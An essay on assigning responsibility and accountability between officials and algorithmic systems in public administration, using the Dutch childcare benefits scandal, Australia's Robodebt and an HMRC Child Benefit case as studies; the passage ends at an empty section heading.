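# Institutionalising human-machine relations before AI is used in the public sector

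## What does it mean to institutionalise the relation between officials and machines?

Public bodies use software to calculate benefits, pick tax returns for audit, score families for the risk of child abuse and answer questions from the public. Officials do part of this work, so someone has to decide how to divide it. The human-machine relation is this division of tasks, authority, information and responsibility between officials and a system. Institutionalising it means establishing that division through binding rules, named roles and routine practice, so that it outlasts the people who set it up. Many who write on the subject think an agency should do this before it starts using a system, and some would ban any system for which this has not been done.

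The demand is partly a reaction to years of governments adopting principles without building institutions to apply them. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) calls on governments to build those institutions, with public registers, disclosure of decisions that AI has shaped and accessible redress as the baseline. *Responsible implementation of AI in government*, Isabell Peters's review of 24 studies, offers some evidence of the gap between principles and institutions. Eight of the studies named no concrete governance mechanism. Eight mentioned standards, but only two mentioned audits and two impact assessments. Peters describes much current practice as symbolic, with agencies endorsing accountability but not arranging for anyone to exercise it.

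### Deciding, and helping someone decide

In automated decision-making, software decides and no official reviews the individual case. For example, a system might read a claimant's income from a tax register and refuse a housing allowance. In decision support, software scores, ranks, drafts or recommends, while an official formally decides.

Definitions of automated decision-making vary. *Just accountability structures* (Hirvonen, 2023) includes decision support in the term, because a focus on full automation would leave out cases like the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where civil servants took part in decisions that an algorithm had influenced. That concern is fair, but decision support and full automation call for different arrangements. With decision support, an agency can give duties to the person who handles each case, whereas with full automation it can give them only to the people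 who design, approve or monitor the system.

AI meant only to support a decision can also end up determining it. In *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study in the UK public sector, one participant said AI should not make decisions on benefits payments or claims. Another described a social worker who had the AI assistant Copilot summarise an assessment. The summary was badly wrong, and if the social worker had not read it, the client might have received the wrong care plan.

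It also matters where the software's rules come from. Programmers write the rules of a hand-coded system. A learned model gets its rules from a training procedure, which developers run over past cases to find the patterns that went with, say, fraud. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five types by what officials and citizens can do with them.

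- Hand-coded systems include the platforms that determine eligibility for benefits in several US states, such as Florida's ACCESS.
- Glass-box systems learn from data, but an expert can still read the result. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using a formula whose weights an auditor can inspect.
- Black-box systems resist inspection even by experts, so auditors have to test their behaviour from outside.
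- General-purpose systems, such as large language models, usually come from an outside company that controls the training. New York City's MyCity chatbot, built on models of this kind, wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips.
- Agentic systems, or AI agents, carry out tasks in several steps and act on other systems as they go.

A readable rule can still be unfair. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a hand-coded rule that refuses benefits after more than six months of continuous unemployment, which may discriminate against women who took maternity leave. But a system's place in the typology does affect how much an official can find out about it, and therefore what an agency can reasonably ask of that official. Research often blurs these differences between types of system. Of the 91 papers the team coded, 41% drew conclusions more general than the system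 under study could support.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility, accountability and liability have different meanings, though people use the words interchangeably in ordinary speech. Responsibility is having a duty for a task or outcome, and the knowledge and power to carry it out. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify conduct to a body that can question, judge and impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. All three fall on people and organisations. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that a machine may support the moral agency of officials but has no moral status, and that the bureaucracy stays legitimate only if its human agents answer to elected officials.

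The definition of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens. He describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, where the actor may be an official or a whole organisation. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences as a result. An agency that publishes its source code is therefore transparent but not yet accountable, because no particular body has to examine the code or can demand an explanation. Public consultation before a launch does not count either, because Bovens treats accountability as happening after the fact.

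On this account, consequences must be possible, even if nobody ever imposes them. Bovens avoids the word "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but can be very effective in securing redress. They may rely on another body to press for action. For example, the NSW Ombudsman tabled *The New Machinery of Government*, a report on machine technology in administrative decisions, in the parliament of New South Wales, which could then press ministers to act. Courts, auditors, professional bodies and interest groups can serve as forums too, and they tend to ask different questions about the same conduct.

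Politicians also use "accountable" as praise, and Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates this virtue from the mechanism of answering to a forum. Institutionalising concerns the mechanism, which an agency may lack even if its staff are conscientious.

A recent British case shows how the three ideas differ. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, compared Child Benefit claims with Home Office travel records to find claimants who had moved abroad. The matching did not involve a learned model. In a pilot between March and December 2024, staff first searched the payroll tax system for signs that the claimant still worked in the UK. That check removed 12% of the matches, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). HMRC dropped the check when it expanded the scheme in August 2025. The National Audit Office, in *HMRC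 must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, found that over 8,000 eligible claimants had their payments suspended without warning. (The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports around 13,700 wrong suspensions, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.) Some families had only taken a short holiday. By some accounts in Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*, the travel data had missed the return journeys of Northern Ireland residents who flew out of Belfast and came home through the Republic.

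Responsibility for establishing where a family lived fell to whoever was working on the enquiry that autumn, but they lacked the employment evidence that would have settled some cases at once. The power to bring the check back presumably lay higher up. Accountability fell on HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, who answered to Parliament's Treasury Committee in a letter of 14 November 2025. Bovens calls this hierarchical accountability, in which the person at the top answers for everyone below, whether or not he handled any claims himself. As for liability, HMRC offered redress to people it had harmed, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of the letter, *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025). An offer of redress is not a legal duty to pay, and a claimant seeking compensation in court would still have had to establish one.

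HMRC did change course, restoring the check and promising to give claimants a month to send evidence before suspending payment. But good questions from a forum in November came too late to help a family whose payments had stopped in September.

### What holds an arrangement in place

HMRC's employment check worked in the pilot but disappeared in the rollout because it was not fixed firmly enough to survive the scheme's growth. *Institutions and Organizations*, by the American sociologist W. Richard Scott, helps explain what could have kept it in place. Scott noticed that theories of institutions differ mostly over why people comply. People may comply because of rewards and penalties, because they feel morally obliged, or because they think any reasonable person in their situation would do the same. Scott calls these the regulative, normative and cultural-cognitive pillars, which in an agency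 amount to rules, professional norms and shared assumptions.

Suppose a rule requires investigators to read the whole file before they stop a payment. A norm supports the rule if investigators look down on colleagues who sign without reading. A shared assumption supports it if nobody in the office would think to treat a computer's score as evidence in itself. Without the norm and the assumption, the rule soon becomes a formality, and if staff assume that the computer is usually right, that assumption undermines the rule.

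Robust institutions usually combine rules, norms and assumptions, but an agency cannot produce all three at the same speed. Scott and Davis, in *How Are Organizations Shaped by Broader Social-Political-Cultural Processes*, observe that rules are easier to design and change than norms or assumptions, but also more superficial. Scott adds that an arrangement first based on rules may later come to depend on norms and assumptions. This limits how much an agency can institutionalise before it uses a machine. It can write rules in advance, but its staff can hardly have settled assumptions about a machine that none of them has used.

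### A benefits agency and its fraud model

Suppose a benefits agency has 100,000 housing claims. About 2,000 of them are wrong, through fraud or honest error, and investigators have time to check 5,000 a year. If they picked claims at random, they would find about 100 wrong ones. A supplier offers a model, trained on the agency's past investigations, that gives every claim a score from 0 to 100. The supplier says investigators would find 1,000 wrong claims if they checked the 5,000 with the highest scores.

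That would be ten times better than chance, but 4,000 of the 5,000 households would still have done nothing wrong. How much they suffer depends on factors outside the model, especially whether their payments continue during an investigation. Somebody also has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable, and that decision should not be left to the supplier by default. *How to account for automated decision systems in the public domain* treats it as a value judgement with far-reaching ethical effects.

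An arrangement for this model would settle at least the following:

- The machine's task and limits. The model ranks claims for checking. It does not suspend payments, and investigators may not cite a score as evidence of fraud.
- Who approves its use. The agency's director signs a dated decision after seeing test results. (Finnish law has a formal version of this step, the deployment decision.)
- Who monitors it. The head of investigations reviews each month how many checks found nothing wrong, and which groups of claimants those checks fell on.
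- Who may stop it. The same person can switch the model off without waiting for the director or the supplier.
- What staff record. They keep the score, the version of the model, the investigator's decision and the reasons for it.
- Where an affected person can complain. A claimant gets a notice, a contact who has the power to restore payment, and a route of appeal outside the agency.

The agency can establish any of these more or less firmly. For example, one experienced investigator might always phone the claimant before stopping a payment. If this is only an informal habit, it ends when the investigator retires. If a manager writes it into the operations manual, it becomes a guideline that new staff will learn. Lawyers call this soft law, which Daly describes in *Accountable Automated Decision-making* as non-binding but intended to guide conduct. A manager with a backlog can usually set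 it aside. The agency could instead create a named role, an officer who must sign before any payment is stopped. This gives people someone to ask, and the post passes to a successor, though a reorganisation can still abolish it. If the legislature makes the phone call a legal duty, the agency cannot waive it and a claimant may be able to enforce it in court.

Hard law is firm, but Daly thinks it is a poor fit for a changing technology, because requirements that made sense for one generation of systems may hold back the next. The agency might therefore put the right of appeal in a statute, since that right should not change with the software, and the monthly review in a manual, since the review probably should change.

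### What "safe" covers, and two forms of the claim

In engineering, safety mostly means that nobody gets hurt. Hirvonen defines it more broadly for the public sector, where safe use means avoiding all kinds of harmful consequences. These include wrongly refused benefits, breaches of rights such as discrimination or the denial of a chance to respond, and physical harm, which a wrong care plan could cause. A system can be unsafe in this sense and still perform well on its owner's measures. The National Audit Office reports that HMRC estimated a return of 14 to 1 on its travel-data scheme, compared with the minimum of 3 to 1 that the Cabinet Office and Treasury usually expect.

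The claim that an arrangement is a precondition for safe use can be weak or strong. The weak claim is that settling responsibility first reduces harm. Although accountability comes after the fact, Bovens points out that officials who expect a forum to question them adjust their policies in advance. Settling responsibility early can also ensure that whoever has the duty has the knowledge and power to carry it out. This helps prevent a responsibility gap, where nobody meets the usual conditions for being held responsible for a harm.

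Evidence against the weak form would be a fair comparison in which agencies with settled arrangements made as many wrongful decisions as similar agencies without them, and took as long to correct them. Evidence that the arrangements did harm, for instance because named officials hid mistakes for fear of punishment, would count against it even more. The HMRC case is evidence against relying on accountability at the top, because the department had an outside auditor and a chief executive who answered to Parliament, and thousands of families still lost payments. It provides little evidence about an arrangement that also fixes which checks must come before a suspension, because HMRC evidently had no such arrangement when it expanded the scheme.

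The strong form of the claim is that no system should be put into use without an arrangement between officials and machines. If taken literally, a single low-stakes exception would refute it, such as a tool for sorting internal mail that an agency switched on without one and that never hurt anyone. More interesting counterexamples would be cases where an agency could only work out a good division of labour by using the system, or where the delay harmed claimants more than the arrangement helped them.

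Some defenders of the strong form would reject harm as the test. Galetta and Hofmann (2023) come close to this position in *Evolving AI-based automation*, where they argue on grounds of legality that public bodies need a relatively detailed legal basis, fixed beforehand, for what an automated system can do. If the benefits agency's model stopped payments without legal authority, the agency would have acted unlawfully even if every family the model picked out had been cheating.

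## What has happened when responsibility was unclear or ignored?

Benefits agencies in the Netherlands and Australia used software to pick out people who might owe money back, then demanded large sums from people who owed little or nothing. Inquiries later obtained internal memos and questioned ministers and officials at public hearings, so it is fairly clear who knew what, and when.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

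Since 2005 the Dutch state has refunded part of the cost of childcare, and parents with the lowest incomes get the largest refunds. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment set the conditions. A benefits office inside the tax administration, which answered to the Ministry of Finance, paid the money in advance and reclaimed it if a parent turned out not to qualify.

In April 2013 a television programme revealed that a Bulgarian gang had fraudulently collected Dutch benefits using false addresses. Four days later the head of the tax administration, the director of the benefits office and a team leader, Paul Veringmeier, decided to speed up work on a risk model for the office that the consultancy Deloitte had proposed. Staff developed, tested and launched it over one long weekend, according to *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of the second of two inquiries by the Tweede Kamer,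 the lower house of the Dutch parliament. Veringmeier testified that they had written no functional design and made no data protection assessment.

The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and scored new ones for the risk of error. It used a few dozen indicators, including income, single parenthood and how long the applicant had held a citizen number, which can reveal that someone immigrated. From at least March 2016 to October 2018, it also factored in whether the applicant was Dutch, although foreign parents had the same right to the benefit.

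An official then checked the selected applications by hand and could ask for more papers, so this was decision support. The score determined who was checked, but the size of the bill depended on an older rule, known in the inquiries as "all or nothing". Suppose childcare cost €12,000 in a year, the state advanced €10,800, and the parents paid only €900 of the remaining €1,200. A proportional rule would treat €11,700 as paid and reclaim €270. Under all or nothing, the office reclaimed the whole €10,800, which had usually gone to the childcare provider long before. A missing signature could have the same result. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired the second inquiry, began his speech on its report with the words of a mother whose bill came to €125,000.

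The office also targeted parents in groups. A special team (CAF) looked for childcare agencies that organised fraud, and the office stopped benefits for all of an agency's clients before examining any of them. Officials spoke of an "80/20" approach, assuming that four in five of these parents were in the wrong. The Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), the report of the first inquiry, found no figures to support that ratio. In the CAF 11 case, the office treated parents this way even though the team had concluded, after consulting prosecutors, that the childcare provider had not committed fraud.

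If officials attributed a debt to intent or gross negligence, the parent lost the right to an affordable repayment plan and had to repay the debt in 24 equal monthly instalments. The state could seize a car or force the sale of a home. Officials labelled between 25,000 and 35,000 people this way from 2012 to 2019. The government later checked a sample and found that 94% of the labels were unjustified by the standards of 2020.

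Warnings had come early. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest administrative court, recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in harrowing cases. The cabinet refused, arguing that the benefits office had to work like a machine. In 2009 the office asked the state's lawyer whether it could reclaim everything from parents who had not paid their share. He said each case needed an individual assessment and saw room for partial awards, though he thought a case could be made for reclaiming everything. The office chose to reclaim everything, and the Council of State upheld that approach until October 2019.

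Several ministers had doubts, but none changed the rule. Weekers, the junior finance minister, wanted in late 2012 to collect only the unpaid share, but dropped the idea after a court ruling. His successor, Wiebes, backed the same idea in late 2014 and was willing to take it to Asscher, the minister for social affairs, if their officials could not agree. They did not agree, nobody reminded Wiebes, and he forgot. Asscher had heard about high repayments, but no proposal to change the rule reached him. In March 2017 an in-house specialist wrote a memo urging the benefits office's management to compensate the CAF 11 parents. Management declined, and nobody told Wiebes about the memo. The Tweede Kamer's committee describes a culture in which everyone defined their own part of the job and nobody took responsibility for the whole.

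The weakness of the case against the CAF 11 parents came to light only after journalists asked questions in 2019. By Christmas Eve, 280 of the 287 had received compensation. A later Tweede Kamer document notes that the cabinet resigned after the first inquiry. Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021) announced the cabinet's lump-sum scheme for other victims. The Dutch data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million in 2021 for three unlawful uses of nationality data. It judged two of them discriminatory, the use of nationality as an indicator in the risk model and its use in searches for organised fraud. Compensation could not repair all the damage. The Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen's *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025) describes lasting harm to children from affected families who had gone into care, including broken relationships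 with their parents.

### Robodebt

The Australian scheme ran on a fixed averaging rule that people had written. It involved no learned model.

Before 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the income that benefit recipients had declared with what employers had reported to the tax office. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the recipient and, if the difference remained, asked the employer for exact payment details. Robodebt kept the comparison but dropped most of the steps that followed, much as HMRC later dropped its payroll check. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), explains the change in an overview that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints.

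Under the new system, recipients had to go online and explain any discrepancy. If they did not reply, could not explain it or confirmed the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period. Where the average exceeded what the recipient could earn without losing benefit, the software raised a debt.

A student might earn A$26,000 in thirteen fortnights of full-time work, then claim benefit for the other thirteen and truthfully declare no income. The student owes nothing, because the Social Security Act based entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. But averaging spreads the money over all 26 fortnights, so the student appears to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above A$150 (simplified figures), the system calculates an overpayment of A$425 a fortnight, or A$5,525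 in total. The scheme's 10% penalty would bring the bill to A$6,077.50.

Recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep them for six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could expect to average most recipients' income without hearing from them.

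Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, ministers received a minute stating that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, signed the minute on 20 February and asked the two departments to work on the necessary changes. By 3 March, the proposal for Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March. Holmes finds it "not credible" that anyone closely involved believed the plan had fundamentally changed in between.

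Eleven years later, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. It also found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. By then the press was attacking the scheme, and Human Services had paused it for repairs, so somebody evidently had the power to stop it. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with legislation, and the department restarted it.

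Individual recipients could appeal to a tribunal, and some won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous rulings against averaging, but the department kept using it in other cases. The practice ended in late 2019, when the government's Solicitor-General advised that averaging did not comply with the law and the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful.

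Estimates of the damage from Robodebt vary with what people count. The state wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). It had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The government that set up the Royal Commission spoke of more than 500,000 victims. A 2020 settlement came to A$1.2 billion. Mothers told the Royal Commission about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

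Few individuals faced consequences, and those who did faced them late. The Labor politician Bill Shorten writes in *Don’t feel sorry for politicians & bureaucrats who facilitated unlawful robodebt scheme* that the Australian Public Service Commission found 12 officials had breached its code of conduct a total of 97 times. It named two of them, including Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services, who said she was a scapegoat. The National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared Campbell, Morrison and two others of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions they had made to its investigators would be inadmissible in a criminal trial.

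Robodebt used no learned model, but it is still evidence about AI, mainly because its failure can't be excused by the difficulty of finding the error. Anyone could have found the error by checking one student's payslips by hand, and lawyers did find it before the launch. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) points out that learned systems behave less predictably than hand-written ones. If officials could not get so visible an error corrected, they would presumably do worse with one hidden in a model's weights. Robodebt also gives no support to the view that opacity is what makes such systems dangerous, since the department would have learned nothing from publishing the code that its lawyers had not already told it.

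### Would settling responsibility first have helped?

For each harm in these two cases, we can ask whether it would still have happened if, before the launch, somebody had had a duty to prevent it and the knowledge and power to do so. We can't tell from the cases how often unclear responsibility leads to harm, because both are famous for having gone wrong.

The case for assigning responsibilities before AI is used is strong for tasks that belonged to nobody. Deloitte assumed that the Dutch benefits office would carry out the data protection assessment, but the office did not. An official with that task would have had to justify the nationality indicator under a privacy law already in force. This might not have been enough to get the indicator removed. Veringmeier told the Tweede Kamer's 2024 committee that he and his colleagues had thought their use of the data complied with that law, and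 the 2020 committee found that the benefits office's legal adviser lacked the independence that advisers had elsewhere in the tax administration. Still, an objection would probably have succeeded, because the office could have dropped the indicator without giving up anything it cared about.

In 2016 Deloitte noted that the office was not retraining the model regularly and that staff did not understand its risk scores. Deloitte also thought that responsibility for the quality of the selection was seriously lacking. Meanwhile, staff were using the scores for more and more purposes.

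It is harder to say whether requiring a second signature would have helped with the intent-or-negligence label. In many cases one official applied the label with no second assessor, and often without recording a proper reason. The requirement would have caught some of these cases. But the office was also under pressure to clear a backlog. A memo from February 2016 proposed giving the label, without any check, to every parent who owed more than €3,000, to deal quickly with 7,000 requests for repayment plans. Among officials who thought this way, a second signature could easily become a formality.

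Robodebt also had tasks that nobody was responsible for. According to the Tasmanian Times' reprint, Holmes found no sign that anyone had considered what legal power the department had to demand answers, or what grounds it had for the 10% penalty. The department launched the online system nationwide in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilot or testing the screens with users. The software sometimes deleted income people had already declared, and it counted some earnings twice. Nobody wanted these faults, and a director who had to sign a dated decision after seeing test results would have had good reason to fix them, unless the savings target mattered more.

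Averaging was different because the savings depended on it. The department expected most of the package's A$1.7 billion to come from income matching, and an honest submission would have required Parliament to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received benefits years before. The responsible officials had legal advice and the power to stop, so giving one of them a clearer job description would have changed little.

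Rules about what decision-makers must be shown might have worked instead. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs legislative change to be lawful, and that any legal advice on the point go with it to other agencies and Cabinet ministers. It also recommended that departments finalise draft advice within three months or record why they had not. Officials could still lie under such rules, but misdescribing a document is riskier when the reader has a copy. The National Anti-Corruption Commission notes that the government has since carried out the reforms to the budget process and to dealings with the Ombudsman, and thinks they should be enough to prevent the same kind of corruption. Holmes was less confident, writing that whether the public service could prevent another Robodebt would depend on the will of the government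 of the day.

The scheme was already subject to an outside forum, the safeguard many people would turn to first. The Ombudsman opened an investigation on its own initiative and asked whether the scheme was legal, but relied on what the departments chose to disclose and so cleared the scheme. The Royal Commission recommended giving officials a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman, and giving the Ombudsman stronger powers to obtain information.

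In the Netherlands, the Finance ministry saw what the all-or-nothing rule did to parents, but the Social Affairs ministry controlled the law that everyone believed would have to change. If the two ministers had been obliged to decide jointly on every serious warning, Wiebes could not have neglected the matter in 2015, and the rule might have ended years earlier. This is the strongest argument for settling responsibility first, but divided responsibility does not explain every failure. In 2009 the benefits office had the lawyer's advice and was free to follow it, since no court had yet ruled. In 2017 its management had the specialist's memo on the CAF 11 parents. Both times, the people who knew about the problem also had the power to act on it, and they chose the harsher course.

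### Harm that came from the policy

The 2020 inquiry is evidence that software was not the whole problem. Parliament's brief to the committee left out blacklists and the use of nationality in risk profiles. The committee concluded that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice based only on the group approach, the all-or-nothing rule and the negligence label. The dates also support this. The all-or-nothing rule dates from 2009, four years before the risk model, and full repayments were already causing families severe hardship in a case that reached Weekers in 2012. The group approach started with human suspicion of a childcare agency, although the CAF team did consult risk scores to see whether a tip involved many high-scoring applications.

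The benefits office also had a financial incentive to cut payments. It received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it earned the sum back every year by paying out less in wrongful benefits, and its leaders managed to that target until 2019. Even its crudest selection rule, a seemingly neutral one that picked out anyone due more than €20,000 a year, affected mainly the poor, because the formula gave the largest benefits to the lowest earners. In the group that this method ranked highest, 82% of households had an income below €20,000, compared with 7% of the others, according to the Tweede Kamer's 2024 committee.

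Income averaging also did harm without automation. In 2015 the Department of Human Services ran a manual version of Robodebt, in which staff raised debts from the same tax data whenever a recipient did not respond. In *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation), the Royal Commission's expert found that averaging contradicted the social security policies of every government since the 1980s. The calculation would have been wrong however tasks were divided between officials and software.

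Automation increased the scale of the reviews. The department had been doing about 20,000 a year, and it now planned to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, roughly fourteen times as many for each year of data. Before, staff had used averaging only in limited circumstances, often when the recipient agreed that the figure was about right. An officer who phoned a student would hear about the thirteen fortnights of work. That conversation was a safeguard, even if nobody had designed it as one, and the business case depended on removing it.

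A person in the loop protects claimants only if that person is allowed to act on what they learn. In August 2009, four years before the Dutch risk model, a memo to the benefits office's management reported unrest among staff who could sense something was wrong in a case but were not allowed to depart from their instructions.

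## What must be true of a person who is named as responsible?

Dutch benefits staff who could not depart from their instructions were badly placed to take responsibility for the results, and so were HMRC's investigators, who lacked employment records. Formally naming either group as responsible would not have helped the families. Philosophers have worked out what a person needs before others can fairly hold them responsible, and engineers who study accidents have worked out what an operator needs to keep a plant or an aircraft safe. The two lists are similar, and an agency can use them to check whether the official it names could do the job.

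### Three conditions, and how software defeats them

The excuses people accept show what they think responsibility requires. Someone who breaks a vase might say that another person pushed them, or that they had no way of knowing the shelf was loose. Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa (2022), in *Designing for Responsibility*, draw three conditions from such excuses. A responsible person must be a moral agent, able to act on purpose and to understand why the action matters morally. They must be free to act on their own judgement and have control over what they do. They must also know enough to foresee the consequences of acting or failing to act.

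Ignorance isn't always an excuse. A manager who never asks for a system's error rates, to avoid having to act on them, has chosen not to know and can't use that as a defence later.

The Dutch risk model made the conditions hard for officials to meet. Each month it sent them every application that scored above 0.8, plus roughly the next 30 to 100, depending on how many they could handle. Officials had to check whatever arrived, so they had little freedom. They also had little knowledge, because they saw the total score but not what had produced it. Moral agency is harder to destroy, since a person at a screen can still think about right and wrong, but a system can leave her without the facts she needs to judge a case. Jeroen van den Hoven pointed out in 1998 that users of such systems become dependent on them for their beliefs. If the score is the only reason an official can give for suspecting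 a parent, she has no independent grounds for agreeing with it or overruling it.

Van den Hoven concluded that other people have a duty to the user. If an official has to make the correct payments on Friday, the official and everyone else concerned must make sure before Friday that the official will be able to. Van den Hoven calls this a meta-task responsibility. It is a moral argument for settling an arrangement before launch, and it doesn't depend on any prediction about harm. A manager who assigns a task but withholds the means of doing it has already failed in a duty, even if every payment turns out to be correct.

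Agencies assign responsibility to claimants too, and the same test applies. Parents in the Netherlands had a duty to apply correctly, but some could not read Dutch well enough to do so. Sattlegger and colleagues relate that errors apparently fell after the tax administration published information in several languages. In October 2018 nationality dropped out of the model because it no longer predicted much. If the translations were the reason, part of the "risk" the model had found in foreign parents was the administration's own failure to explain the rules.

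### Harms that nobody can answer for

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can meet the conditions for responsibility for some machines. With ordinary devices, he says, the maker specifies what the device will do, in a manual or through common understanding, and whoever uses it on those terms takes over control. For example, the owner of a candle is responsible if it burns normally and sets fire to the house, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes.

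A machine that keeps learning after delivery does not fit this division. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that films the ground, records how difficult each stretch was to cross, and uses those records to choose its route. It falls into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer wrote a sensible algorithm, but the route also depended on records the vehicle had gathered on Mars. Neither of them could have predicted the fall, so Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame either. Society can either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

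The argument applies to fewer government systems than its fame suggests. Robodebt's averaging rule did not learn from data, and anyone who read it could predict what it would do. The Dutch model is a borderline case. Sattlegger and colleagues describe it as adjusting its own weights as officials checked more applications, but Deloitte found in 2016 that the office was not retraining it regularly. An agency can also freeze a model between updates and have someone test each new version before staff use it.

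Even a frozen model will surprise people in individual cases. Matthias describes a system that looks for lung cancer in microscope images, for use in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant more false alarms. Matthias says the programmer cannot justly be blamed for a healthy patient's false diagnosis, provided the system's limits were clearly known. But somebody chose that balance of errors, and somebody chose to use the system knowing what the balance was. Similarly, the director of the benefits agency that checks the 5,000 housing claims with the highest fraud scores can't know which households the model will wrongly pick out, but she does know there will be about 4,000 of them. She can be responsible for accepting that number, and for what happens to those families while they are investigated, even if nobody could have foreseen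 any one family's score.

Most responsibility gaps in public agencies probably have a more ordinary cause. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard to find one who is responsible for the result. The necessary knowledge and power may well be split between different people. Deloitte and the Dutch benefits office both contributed to the risk model, but neither carried out the data protection assessment. Software adds to the problem because outcomes then also depend on suppliers, programmers and the bodies that collected the data.

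Sattlegger and colleagues tried to divide responsibility for the Dutch model's harm but could not do it to their own satisfaction. They think it would be unfair to blame the developers or the officials who used it, because the conditions for responsibility were missing. That is plausible for a caseworker but may be too generous to people higher up. Sattlegger and colleagues worked from published reports, which mostly described what departments did, whereas the parliamentary inquiries could trace some of the scandal's other harms to particular managers.

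The opposite mistake is to blame an operator who barely controls the system. Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this position. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, draws on Elish's work to warn that rules requiring human oversight can put people in this position.

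He also discusses a case that fits the metaphor less neatly. In March 2018 a self-driving car Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the test driver was looking at her phone. Most press coverage focused on the driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that her conduct was the probable cause, but it also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency, which is a predictable result of watching a machine that usually works. The driver was not a pure crumple zone, because she could have braked, but Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly.

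### Why it is not enough to be in the loop

"Meaningful human control" began as a demand in debates about weapons that select their own targets. Many states supported it, although nobody had said exactly what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out to define it. They note that a person can be in the loop and still not be in control. The person may influence one part of a process while a more important part is out of reach, or may do no more than press a button when a light comes on. They propose two conditions instead:

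- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- **Tracing.** It is always possible to trace what the system did back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation, someone who understands both the system and their own moral position.

Tracking and tracing can fail separately. Robodebt failed on tracking because averaging erased the fortnightly earnings on which entitlement depended. It did much better on tracing, since several lawyers and senior officials fully understood what averaging did. Conversely, a model might respond to all the right facts but fail on tracing because the consultants who understood it have left.

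The tracing condition suits public administration because the responsible person does not have to decide each case, and in full automation nobody does. The tracking condition is harder to apply because someone has to say which moral reasons are relevant. Robodebt responded very well to the department's wish to save money, but that does not satisfy the condition. In a public agency, the law partly determines which reasons are relevant, since officials may not save money by charging people for debts they do not owe, but it rarely settles how many false alarms are tolerable.

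Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also separate moral blame from legal liability. Some forms of liability require only that someone caused the harm, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and the capacity to do otherwise. A legislature can therefore make an agency compensate people for its software's mistakes without first establishing who is morally to blame. However, compensation would not give anyone the means to prevent the next mistake.

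### Does the machine take a share?

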